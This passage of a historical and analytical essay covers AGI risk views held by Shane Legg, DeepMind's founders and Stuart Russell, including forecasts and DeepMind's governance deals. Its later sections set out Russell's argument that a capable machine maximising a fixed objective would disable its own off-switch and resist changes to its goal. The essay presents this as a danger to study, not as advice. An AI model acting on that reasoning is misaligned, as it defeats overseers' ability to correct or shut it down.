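Carl Shulman objected in the comments that people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience did not share Legg's dates, and asked how Legg could be 90% confident in a window of 18 years. Legg replied that very few people followed all the relevant fields and that the ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher who specialised in both fields and disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," then dismissed Tenenbaum's approach as unlikely to be much help in building AGI. Shulman's argument was the stronger one, because Legg's inside knowledge was a fair reason to favour earlier dates than other people did, but did not justify being so sure of them.

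The reply also suggests Legg would have preferred to be wrong. A talk he gave to about 50 people in London in October 2009, described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009), helps explain why. On his last slide, Legg imagined many research groups building brain-like AGI on desktop machines in the early 2020s. Groups with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. He expected there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning no method for keeping an AI safe for humanity however intelligent it became.

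### The 2011 interview

Legg gave his bluntest statements to Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts from 2011 onwards, according to AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts. Kruel published the answers on the forum LessWrong. When Legg answered, DeepMind was about a year old and Google had not yet bought it, so he had less reason to guard his words than he did later.

Kruel first asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, if no war or other disaster interfered. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

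The second question was about the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. These figures assume that the AI has been built badly, a condition that people who repeat them tend to leave out, and Legg did not say how likely that was. Even the bottom of his range, 5%, is a very high chance of human extinction. He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

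Kruel then asked how quickly a human-level system could improve itself to a massively superhuman level. Legg suspected that its human designers would scale it up at first, and that the machine would then probably start to improve itself. He did not know how fast this second stage would go. It might be very fast, or it might be impossible because returns to extra computing power diminished too steeply. He was therefore much less committed to an intelligence explosion than to a date for human-level AI, although he had presented I. J. Good's argument for such an explosion in his thesis without much qualification.

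Legg's answer on safety research is the strongest reason not to count him as a straightforward supporter of claim 5. Asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting to build AGI, he saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they would struggle to make one safe. They could usefully study some theoretical questions, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. This is uncomfortable given his own timetable. If people can analyse safety properly only once they understand AGI, and understanding AGI is most of what it takes to build one, the time left for safety work could be very short. The view was also convenient for someone who had just founded a company to build AGI, though that does not make it wrong. MIRI started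 from the same difficulty but concluded that the theoretical work had to come first.

Legg told Kruel that he wanted much more money for work on the risks, but that simply adding money might not help and could make things worse. He thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, and that the study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AGI within their lifetimes. He considered awareness too low, but was nervous about what would happen when it rose. He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Among threats to human survival, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

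The last question was what milestone would make Legg expect human-level AI within five years. He said "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it learned between games. By 2015, DeepMind's Atari program had achieved the first of these but not the second.

### One forecast with two different spreads

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the probability rises fairly quickly and then has a long tail of later dates. If the logarithm has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

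$$\text{mode}=e^{m-s^2},\qquad \text{median}=e^{m},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{m+s^2/2}$$

The mode is 13 years after the end of 2011, and the mean is 16 years after. Dividing the mean by the mode gives $e^{3s^2/2}=16/13$, so $s\approx0.37$ and the median is about 14.9 years, near the end of 2026. Dividing and multiplying the median by $e^{1.28s}\approx1.61$ gives 10% and 90% points of 9.3 and 24 years, or roughly 2021 and 2036.

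This distribution has a similar middle to the interview forecast but a much narrower spread, with about 15 years between the 10% and 90% points instead of 32. In the interview, Legg left a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050, compared with about 0.5% in the blog version. Both forecasts exclude disasters, so that exclusion cannot explain the difference. Perhaps he answered Kruel quickly with round numbers, or Kruel's request for a 90% date made him think harder about how he might be wrong.

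The blog version agrees with the range Legg gave in 2009, which was 2018 to 2036. The shortest period that contains 90% of the same distribution, measured from the end of 2009, runs from 2018 to about 2037. So he had a consistent curve in mind and departed from it in the interview. The wider range is easier to defend, for the reason Shulman gave. The difference hardly affects Legg's place on the scale of five claims, since on either version he held claim 2, that human-level AI is plausible within decades, more firmly and precisely than almost anyone in the field.

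### Old remarks in new articles

Legg's bluntest statements therefore date from before 2014. In 2014 and 2015 he mostly appeared alongside others, on the panel in Puerto Rico, where the Chatham House rule applied, among the signers of the open letter, and as a co-author of a DeepMind essay. Writers who wanted a quotation from him went back to the older material. *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears About The Power*, an undated article, presented the 2011 interview as evidence that Legg thought his own team's advances might cause human extinction. It quoted his remark that extinction would probably happen eventually, but left out the distinction he had drawn between one year and a million. *Superintelligence FAQ*, written about two years after Google bought DeepMind, attributed two phrases to his "interviews". The first, "the number one risk for this century", is from 2011,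 but the second, "something approaching absolute power", is from his thesis.

A reader in 2015 could easily have taken these for Legg's current views as a Google executive, and they probably were, because he forecast the same date in 2011 and in 2023. TIME's 2023 profile of him reported that he used to raise AGI and its risks with job applicants at DeepMind to see how they reacted, since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. Legg had no public audience to impress in a job interview, so this is good evidence that he meant what he had written.

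### How the forecast has aged

Legg told TIME that he had predicted a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 more than two decades earlier, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and had not changed his mind. This account was slightly inaccurate. According to his 2009 post, he had predicted 2025 for the previous ten years and first arrived at 2028 when he calculated an average. Still, his forecast has changed unusually little over that time. Patel's podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, from Legg's time as chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, also reports that he expected AGI around 2028.

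Legg said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought he was "pretty crazy" for the prediction. But in 2023 both began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, which puts Legg's date at the early end of their range.

His view of safety did change. Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, which mentions the thesis, records that Legg wanted to contribute to AI safety but was "not expecting much" because the problem was so tricky. The text is on a fan-run wiki and is less reliable than the other sources, though it fits his 2009 slide. By 2023 he led DeepMind's technical AGI safety team and told TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028. He thought later work had dealt with many of the early difficulties, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this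 into account. His numbers are still not very comforting, because a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and a 30% chance that the safety problem was still unsolved would give a 15% chance of both if the two were independent.

In December 2011 Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 researchers had built learned systems with each of these abilities, but nobody seems to have combined them all in one system. Readers who later checked the prediction pointed to DeepMind's Gato of 2022, a single network that played games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm. If Gato counts, proto-AGI arrived more than two years later than he expected.

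The blog distribution for Legg's main forecast gave a 49% chance that human-level AGI would exist by early October 2026. If it does not yet exist, the same curve now implies a 50% chance by about the beginning of 2031 and about a 29% chance by the end of 2028. Someone who still gave 50% for 2028 would need to think that progress since 2011 has been better than Legg expected. The forecast may be difficult to score, since Legg also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny human-level AGI had arrived when it did.

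## Demis Hassabis and DeepMind's public position

After the sale to Google, Legg's two co-founders did most of the public speaking and were much more reassuring than he had been. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2015 he told audiences that human-level AI was "many decades away". Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the company's applied work, called existential risk a distraction. Both men still signed the open letter, and the founders had already negotiated a contract with Google about who would control an AGI.

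### The terms of the 2014 sale

When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google did not confirm the board's existence when it announced the purchase, and according to The Guardian, the public learned of it from a leak to the technology news site The Information. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) reports that Hassabis spoke about it more openly in a lecture at the British Museum in November 2015. When an audience member accused him of taking "the Yankee dollar", he answered that he had chosen Google partly because senior people there thought an ethics committee was a good idea, and that DeepMind had already ruled out military and intelligence applications.

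In 2014 Hassabis had treated the subject more lightly. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he told MIT Technology Review with a laugh, and added that "we are on the first rungs of the ladder". 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* quoted the exchange. The MIT Technology Review writer took the ethics board as a strong sign that Hassabis expected swift progress towards a powerful new form of AI.

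The contract behind the board was more ambitious than Hassabis's tone suggested. Hodson investigated the companies' relationship in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine, which 9to5Google summarised. According to a person familiar with the deal, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

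DeepMind's founders would hardly have bargained over who should control AGI if they had thought it was a fantasy. But the clause is poor evidence of when they expected it, because "whenever" could mean 2028 or 2128. It may also have been an easy concession for Google, which would lose nothing by it if DeepMind never succeeded. A board with legal control could stop a company from misusing an AGI, or refuse to let anyone switch it on, but it could do little about a running system that resisted correction, which is the problem in the control section of the priorities document.

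Some people in the field thought even the ethics board was pretentious. One machine-learning researcher told a reporter in 2014 that it smacked of self-aggrandizement, because AI was a very long way from needing that kind of ethical attention.

### What became of the board and the military ban

When asked about the board at a Bloomberg conference in June 2015, Suleyman would not name its members and said only, "We will make it public in due course," according to Business Insider's *Google*. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met.

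Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a Google safety council that met only once, at SpaceX, with Musk, Hassabis and Google's Larry Page among those present. The account relies on the recollections of people around Musk, who came away unimpressed. The council may not have been the Ethics Board in the contract, but if it was, the board cannot have supervised much. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the clause on AGI would still bind Google, and it would matter only once DeepMind had built something that both sides agreed to call AGI.

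The end of the military ban is much better documented. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), the interviewer pointed out that Google now sold services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, among others, and asked Hassabis whether he had compromised in order to build AGI. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He also noted that anyone could now use openly released models nearly as good as the best private ones. For custom work, he wanted DeepMind to concentrate on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

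These are serious reasons for changing a policy, but they do not support his claim that "Nothing's changed about our principles". He described those principles as requiring that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, whereas in 2014 DeepMind had excluded all military work without weighing each case. The point about open models explains why a refusal by Google would not keep AI away from armies, but it gives no reason for Google to supply them.

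The argument resumed in July 2026, when a researcher resigned over terms that Google had accepted from the US Department of War. By the researcher's account, the terms let the department use Google's models for almost anything it wanted, including autonomous weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, called this a cautionary tale, since Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing of the kind would happen. That description is fair. The founders had strong bargaining power in 2014, when they could still have sold to someone else or stayed independent, but their clearest condition lasted about a decade.

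### What the founders said in 2015

The fullest statement of the company's position is *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), an essay that all three founders signed in January 2015, the month of the open letter. They wrote it for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and other intellectuals, and that year's question was about machines that think. The founders said they had been arguing for years that machine learning was advancing quickly, and that everyone should think "very seriously" about the safety and ethics of AI. They recalled that many researchers had been very sceptical of DeepMind when it started.

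The founders also disagreed with people who had begun to predict that human-level AI "might be just around the corner". They thought researchers could solve the remaining technical problems, some of them long-standing, but that this would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power and ideas from neuroscience. The delay would be useful because it would give the field time to deal with "subtle safety and ethical questions".

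Hassabis and colleagues accepted claim 1 (the case for research now) and a loose version of claim 2 (human-level AI within decades). They did not discuss superintelligence, and they mentioned doomsday only as a Hollywood image that had spread to the news. Legg had once talked about extinction much more bluntly.

Hassabis went further at a news conference that seems to have accompanied the Atari paper in February. TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers* quoted him as saying "We're many, many decades away" from any technology that people needed to worry about. He still thought it good to start the conversation, because people could use AI, like any powerful new technology, for good or ill. His warning was about misuse, whereas Claim 4 describes a danger that doesn't require bad intentions.

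Suleyman was more dismissive at the Bloomberg conference in June. He said existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". He described AI as a powerful tool that people control and whose capabilities they limit, as they do with washing machines and tractors. Business Insider reported that he also spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters, which he presented as more urgent.

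Suleyman had signed the open letter five months earlier. Signing it was consistent with his comparison with tractors, but the comparison fits poorly with the section on control in the attached priorities document. Suleyman took for granted the control that the drafters thought needed research. The comparison fails on this point because a tractor has no objective of its own that stopping the engine would frustrate.

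Bell quoted Hassabis as saying in the November lecture that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away" but that "we should start the debate now". When someone raised Stephen Hawking's fears, Hassabis replied that he had talked to Hawking at length about DeepMind's approach and thought Hawking had come away "quite reassured". He said that the current problems were "much more prosaic" and that it was easy to get carried away with science fiction.

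Hassabis was more cautious when asked that evening whether DeepMind's published work might fall into the wrong hands. He said that the company published almost everything but might not always do so, and would have to decide case by case. He was answering a question about danger and accepted its premise, though a company can also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

### How "many decades" fits with 2028

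In 2011 Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and 2028 was only 13 years after these statements. The founders may have disagreed with each other, Hassabis and Suleyman may have softened their views for the press or for Google, or the statements may conflict less than they seem to.

The joint essay is fairly easy to reconcile with Legg's forecast. Something 13 years away is not just around the corner. "A generation of talented researchers" could mean a cohort of people, who might finish the job in 13 years, or a period of 25 years or more, which would put arrival in 2040 at the earliest. A log-normal curve fitted to the figures in Legg's 2011 interview gives about a 20% chance of arrival after 2040. So even if the phrase meant the longer period, Legg was signing a sentence about an outcome he thought quite possible, though not the most likely.

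"Many decades" is much harder to reconcile with Legg's forecasts. If it means at least three decades, Hassabis expected human-level AI no earlier than 2045. The interview curve gives about a 14% chance that it would take that long, and the narrower curve from Legg's blog gives about 1%. In November, Hassabis applied the phrase to human-level AI itself, though his February remark might have referred to a dangerous technology that would arrive well after it.

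Hassabis and Legg may have meant different things by "human-level". In recent years Hassabis has set a very high bar. He told Perrigo that an AGI should have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and that his test was whether it could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. His 2015 lecture suggests the same standard, since he guessed there that directing films as well as Ridley Scott would be one of the last things a computer could do, "if ever". A machine with ordinary human abilities could exist for years before it passed such a test. But he also told Perrigo that DeepMind's definition had been consistent all along, and he now expects a machine to meet it within a few years. A demanding definition may therefore explain part of his difference from Legg in 2015, but it cannot explain why his own date has moved so far.

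Suleyman and Legg probably had a real disagreement. Suleyman compared AI to household appliances and told his audience to worry about natural disasters instead, and it is difficult to imagine Legg giving that talk. The word "distraction" is weaker evidence, because someone could believe that AI might wipe out humanity and still find the public debate about it unhelpful. Suleyman also had a different job. He was responsible for putting DeepMind's technology into Google's products, and he told the conference that the company was building it for that purpose.

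The case for softening is strongest for Hassabis, and some of the evidence is his own recollection. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford about the company's history (McDowell 2026), he said that AI had progressed "maybe even on the better side" of what he had imagined 20 years earlier. He said the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was probably how well transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, worked for language. He expected AGI in about 2030. If he had sincerely expected it in 2045 or later, he should remember being more surprised, although the success of transformers alone could have brought his estimate forward by decades. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he also said that the founders thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a 20-year project, which would have been an odd description if they believed AGI was many decades away.

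He told the Stanford audience that he had thought about the consequences from the beginning, "because we were planning for success", and that he had been very worried 10 and 15 years earlier about companies racing each other to AGI. These are recollections, and people who turn out to be right tend to remember being surer than they were. The contract is better evidence because it dates from the time. Although it gives no date for AGI, it shows that the founders were much more concerned about who would control AGI than their mild remarks to reporters suggested.

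Google was probably not the only reason for the reticence. Hodson's article opens with Hassabis speaking at a conference near San Francisco in August 2010, more than three years before the sale. Hassabis stalled partway through his first sentence, before the word "AGI". Hodson took this for nerves at stating so large an ambition aloud, which would have been reasonable, since most of the field thought the ambition ridiculous. But the sale did make the founders more guarded. Shortly after it, Legg declined a follow-up interview in which he would have been asked whether his views on the risk had changed since 2011, explaining that DeepMind was not doing any media at the time. When the founders did speak, they were careful to repeat the same points. In June, Suleyman repeated a joke from the Edge essay, Peter Norvig's line that people had gone from lamenting AI's failure to lamenting its success.

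Suleyman most likely called the danger remote because he believed it was. Hassabis probably expected AGI later than Legg did but sooner than "many decades" implied, and chose that phrase to calm journalists and sceptical colleagues without committing himself to a year. No private statement from 2014 or 2015 in which Hassabis gives a date has come to light. Such a statement would be better evidence of what he expected then than anything he has said since.

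His public statements in those two years were therefore weaker than his signature might suggest. He endorsed claim 1 and called for early discussion, which falls short of the early technical work in claim 5. He did not publicly support claim 4.

### The extinction statement and after

Hassabis became more outspoken as AI improved. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, he told TIME that he would advocate "*not* moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in the field to experimenters who did not realise they were holding dangerous material. He did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. He reportedly thought a pause would achieve little by itself.

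Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it. Legg, Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement commits signers to much more than the 2015 letter did, because it names extinction, which the letter's drafters had avoided. It gives no probability or cause, so someone who feared only terrorists with AI-designed viruses could have signed it.

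In 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that he worried about bad actors and, separately, about the technology itself, as systems became more autonomous and began to improve themselves. He said people would need safeguards that such systems could not remove, which he called "an extremely difficult challenge". This is essentially claim 4. Asked whether AI systems would seek power and escape control by default, he said that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk, and he took the disagreement between famous researchers as evidence of this. He said keeping control might turn out to be easier than the pessimists feared, but the risk was still significant and people had to deal with it ahead of time.

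His predicted dates for AGI also moved closer. In April 2025 he thought it was perhaps five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. By the time of the Stanford conversation, his estimate was 2030, give or take a year. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI would arrive within two to three years, according to a Chinese report of the interview (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). That means late 2028 or 2029, which is within about a year of the date Legg had been giving since 2011.

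At Stanford he said he would have preferred AGI to come out of a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later than it now will, while researchers used specialised systems to cure diseases. Instead, the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that takes longer to make its product safe loses ground to one that does not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. DeepMind is under the same pressure. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, it operated for years without having to contribute to Google's profits before it became central to Google's main products.

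In July 2026 Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body for the most advanced AI. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. He was partly responding to the Trump administration's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release with no established procedure to follow.

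Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that Hassabis had acknowledged a pivotal moment in history, but complained that he had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. The possible slowdown is at least the start of a plan, though it depends on competitors agreeing to it at the worst possible moment. Soares also objected that Hassabis had glossed over what experts disagreed about, which Soares took to be whether the chance of total catastrophe was about 5% or at least 50%. He thought a reader could finish the essay without realising that extinction was at issue. This reticence is milder than that of 2015, since Hassabis did write of the need to "maintain control" of systems that improve themselves.

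On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow its development of more capable AI. Hassabis replied the next day that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that, although the details needed work, "the direction is correct". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* carried the full post, in which he also mentioned his own proposal. He did not commit Google to anything. Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, including models still in training, whereas Hassabis's July plan relied on tests shortly before launch. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who advises Anthropic, made this difference explicit in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*, saying that voluntary testing before release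 had been right for 2023 but was no longer enough. By then Hassabis was chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, and no longer DeepMind's chief executive, so it is less clear than it was in July how far he could bind the laboratory.

According to 程, he said in the October interview that regulating something people did not yet fully understand would be completely wrong, and that bad regulation did more harm than none. He had made a similar point at Stanford while calling for government involvement, so this was probably not a retreat from his position in September. At Stanford he argued that any rule written two years earlier would be "ancient history", and that oversight had to change as quickly as the technology. He seems to oppose detailed laws and to want a body that keeps revising its tests. He estimates that AGI is two to three years away, which would give such a body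 very little time to learn its job.

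## Stuart Russell and the argument from misspecified objectives

Stuart Russell was a Berkeley professor who had no company trying to build AGI and never published a prediction of when it would arrive. Among the prominent researchers, he made the most careful public case for claim 4, that superintelligence could cause catastrophe without malice. He argued that the danger arises because AI researchers deliberately build machines to maximise whatever objective people give them.

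### From the textbook to the newspapers

Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World* had led him to ask of his own field, "What if you succeed?" In the scene, a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none has an answer. Russell thought his question would be just as awkward for the leading figures in AI. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with a section on it, which by his own account reached no firm conclusion.

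By the third edition of their textbook, in 2010, Russell and Norvig had much more to say about the risks of AI. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), they gave a paragraph or two each to unemployment, loss of accountability and three other risks, and three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. They described three ways this could happen. A system could misread the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. People could give it the wrong objective. If they told it to minimise human suffering, for example, its best plan would be to kill everyone quickly, since people always find some way to suffer. Or a system that learns could gradually turn into something its designers never intended, which Russell and Norvig considered the most serious of the three. In 2014 and 2015 Russell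 mainly emphasised wrong objectives.

MIRI reported that 1,200 universities used the book, so many students had a textbook that discussed AI and human extinction about four years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Probably few courses reached that discussion, in section 26.3, and it was fairly detached. Russell and Norvig reported the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and of Steve Omohundro, another early writer on the risk, and concluded only that a system able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards.

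Russell wrote in 2019 that by 2013 he had become convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. His actions at the time support that recollection. He organised a panel on the effects of AI at the field's international conference in 2013, and that November he tried out his ideas on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He said there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming.

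In April 2014 he took this message to a much larger audience in an article written with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote it in response to *Transcendence*, a film in which activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor and his uploaded mind then threatens to take over the world. The Huffington Post published the article on 19 April. The headline of The Independent's version, *Stephen Hawking* (2014), credited it to Hawking. The four wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They added that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could.

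The four scientists also complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profits was doing serious research on the problem. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted that Russell, Hawking and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tegmark was president of another, the Future of Life Institute. The article is good evidence that Russell was willing to put his name to claims 3 and 5 in public. It is weaker evidence on claim 4, because the four gave no reason why a machine would do anything harmful.

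The January 2015 open letter, which Russell helped draft, reuses almost word for word a sentence from this article about what people might achieve once AI tools magnify human intelligence. In the article, the sentence leads up to a warning that success might be the last event in human history. The letter leaves out that warning.

Russell supplied the missing reason in November 2014, in a comment on *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier had argued that the idea of AI as a new kind of being was close to a religious myth, and that it harmed engineering and cheated the people whose data made the programs work. He thought that if small drones began killing people, it would hardly matter whether terrorists or an algorithm directed them, because the drones themselves would be the problem. Russell replied that the main concern was "simply the ability to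 make high-quality decisions", which required neither consciousness nor evil intent. He added that a decision-maker would not need drones, since the internet would connect it to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted the main part of the comment as a description of its own position, so by then Russell and Bostrom's group largely agreed on this argument.

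### The steps of the argument

Russell began with the standard account of a rational machine. It considers each available action $a$, estimates how likely each outcome $o$ would be, and picks the action with the highest expected value:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Most AI research improves the machine's search through possible actions or its estimates of the probabilities $P$. It takes as given the utility function $U$, which scores every outcome. In his January 2015 essay for Edge, Russell objected to this division of labour, writing that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". When a machine does something terrible because $U$ was wrong, researchers say that the decision was excellent and the fault lay elsewhere, an excuse nobody would accept from a person.

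The next step is that people cannot write down $U$ correctly. They care about a great many things, and they never mention many of them because a human assistant would not need to be told. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not think to exclude his food.

Russell argued that when an objective omits some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push those variables to extreme values, because it can usually get a little more of what it is maximising by using them up. If one of those variables measures something people care about, they may lose nearly all of it.

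The last step is the shutdown argument, which also appears in the priorities document. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of completing its task, and the other 10% is the chance that someone switches it off first. Disabling the switch would remove that risk, but the extra work would add a 1% chance of failure. Its chance of success would rise from 90% to 99%, so a machine that maximises its chance of success disables the switch. The same reasoning applies to nearly any objective, and to acquiring resources, as Russell noted in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, an undated set of slides. He added that a machine is more likely to succeed if nobody changes its goal.

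Yann LeCun and others have objected that machines will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answered that nobody has to build it in, because staying switched on is a subgoal of almost any objective. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that the program might understand the trouble but would have no reason to avoid it if its objective left that trouble out.

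I think the argument about the switch does not cover every AI system, because it applies only to a machine that can represent its own switch and work out what would happen if someone used it. DeepMind's Atari program persistently maximised its score, but its input was four small images of a video game screen, which contained no information about its plug. Russell restricted the claim to "sufficiently capable" systems, so the argument gives little indication of when the danger begins.

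### A worked example

Suppose a machine has a budget of 10 to divide between output $x$ and safety $s$. People value both, with diminishing returns, so that the true value of any division is

$$V=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{s},\qquad x+s=10$$

The best division is 5 and 5, which is worth $2\sqrt5\approx4.47$. But the designers mention only output, so the machine maximises $x$ by putting all 10 into output and nothing into safety. That division is worth $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, so people lose about 1.3 because of the omission.

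With a budget of 1,000, the machine again spends everything on output. The result is worth 31.6, compared with a possible 44.7, so the loss has grown to 13.1. In general the loss is $(\sqrt2-1)\sqrt{B}$ for a budget of $B$, so the same mistake in the objective causes a larger loss when the machine has more resources.

The example assumes that output and safety compete for one budget, that the objective leaves safety out entirely, that the machine finds the exact maximum, and that nobody stops it first. If maximizing output also produced safety, leaving safety out of the objective would do no harm.

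The example also falls well short of catastrophe. People always get about 71% of the best possible value, however large the budget, and the careless machine leaves them ten times better off with a budget of 1,000 than with a budget of 10. A disaster requires that no amount of $x$ can make up for a lack of $s$, as with an air supply. If the true value were $\sqrt{x}\times\sqrt{s}$, a machine that provided no safety would produce nothing from a budget of 1,000, where 500 was possible. So the conclusion that a machine will ruin everything if it neglects something requires a premise about human values as well as one about machines.

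Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions more generally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a robot changes the world step by step to increase an objective that covers only some of the attributes people care about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They proved that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This is because if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the objective, and score higher, so the process could not have settled.

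They then asked when this makes people arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, it happens if no feasible gain in other attributes can make up for an unlimited loss of any one attribute, and if the missing attribute can fall far enough. In the square-root example, safety cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. They found that true value rises at first and then falls as the system keeps optimising. An engineer who checked only the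 early results would conclude that the objective was working.

### Learning the objective from behaviour

Russell's remedy was to have machines learn the objective through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works out what reward function would make those actions sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Russell had worked on the inverse problem since 1998, long before he publicly connected it with extinction.

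Russell's example in the Edge essay is a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot's goal is to help its owner get what she wants, and her behaviour is evidence about what that is. It should not come to want coffee for itself.

Russell did not think this would be easy. He described people as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values differ from place to place. Weakness of will is a particular problem for the method. If a robot watches a smoker who wishes he could stop, and assumes that he acts in his own best interest, it will conclude that he wants cigarettes and fetch him more. To avoid this, the robot must know which actions are mistakes, which it cannot learn from the actions alone.

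Even perfectly rational behaviour doesn't identify a single reward function, because many reward functions fit the same actions. The owner may love the taste of coffee, or she may dislike it and want to avoid a headache. A reward function that gives every outcome the same score also fits, since any behaviour is then as good as any other. The method therefore needs further assumptions to choose among them.

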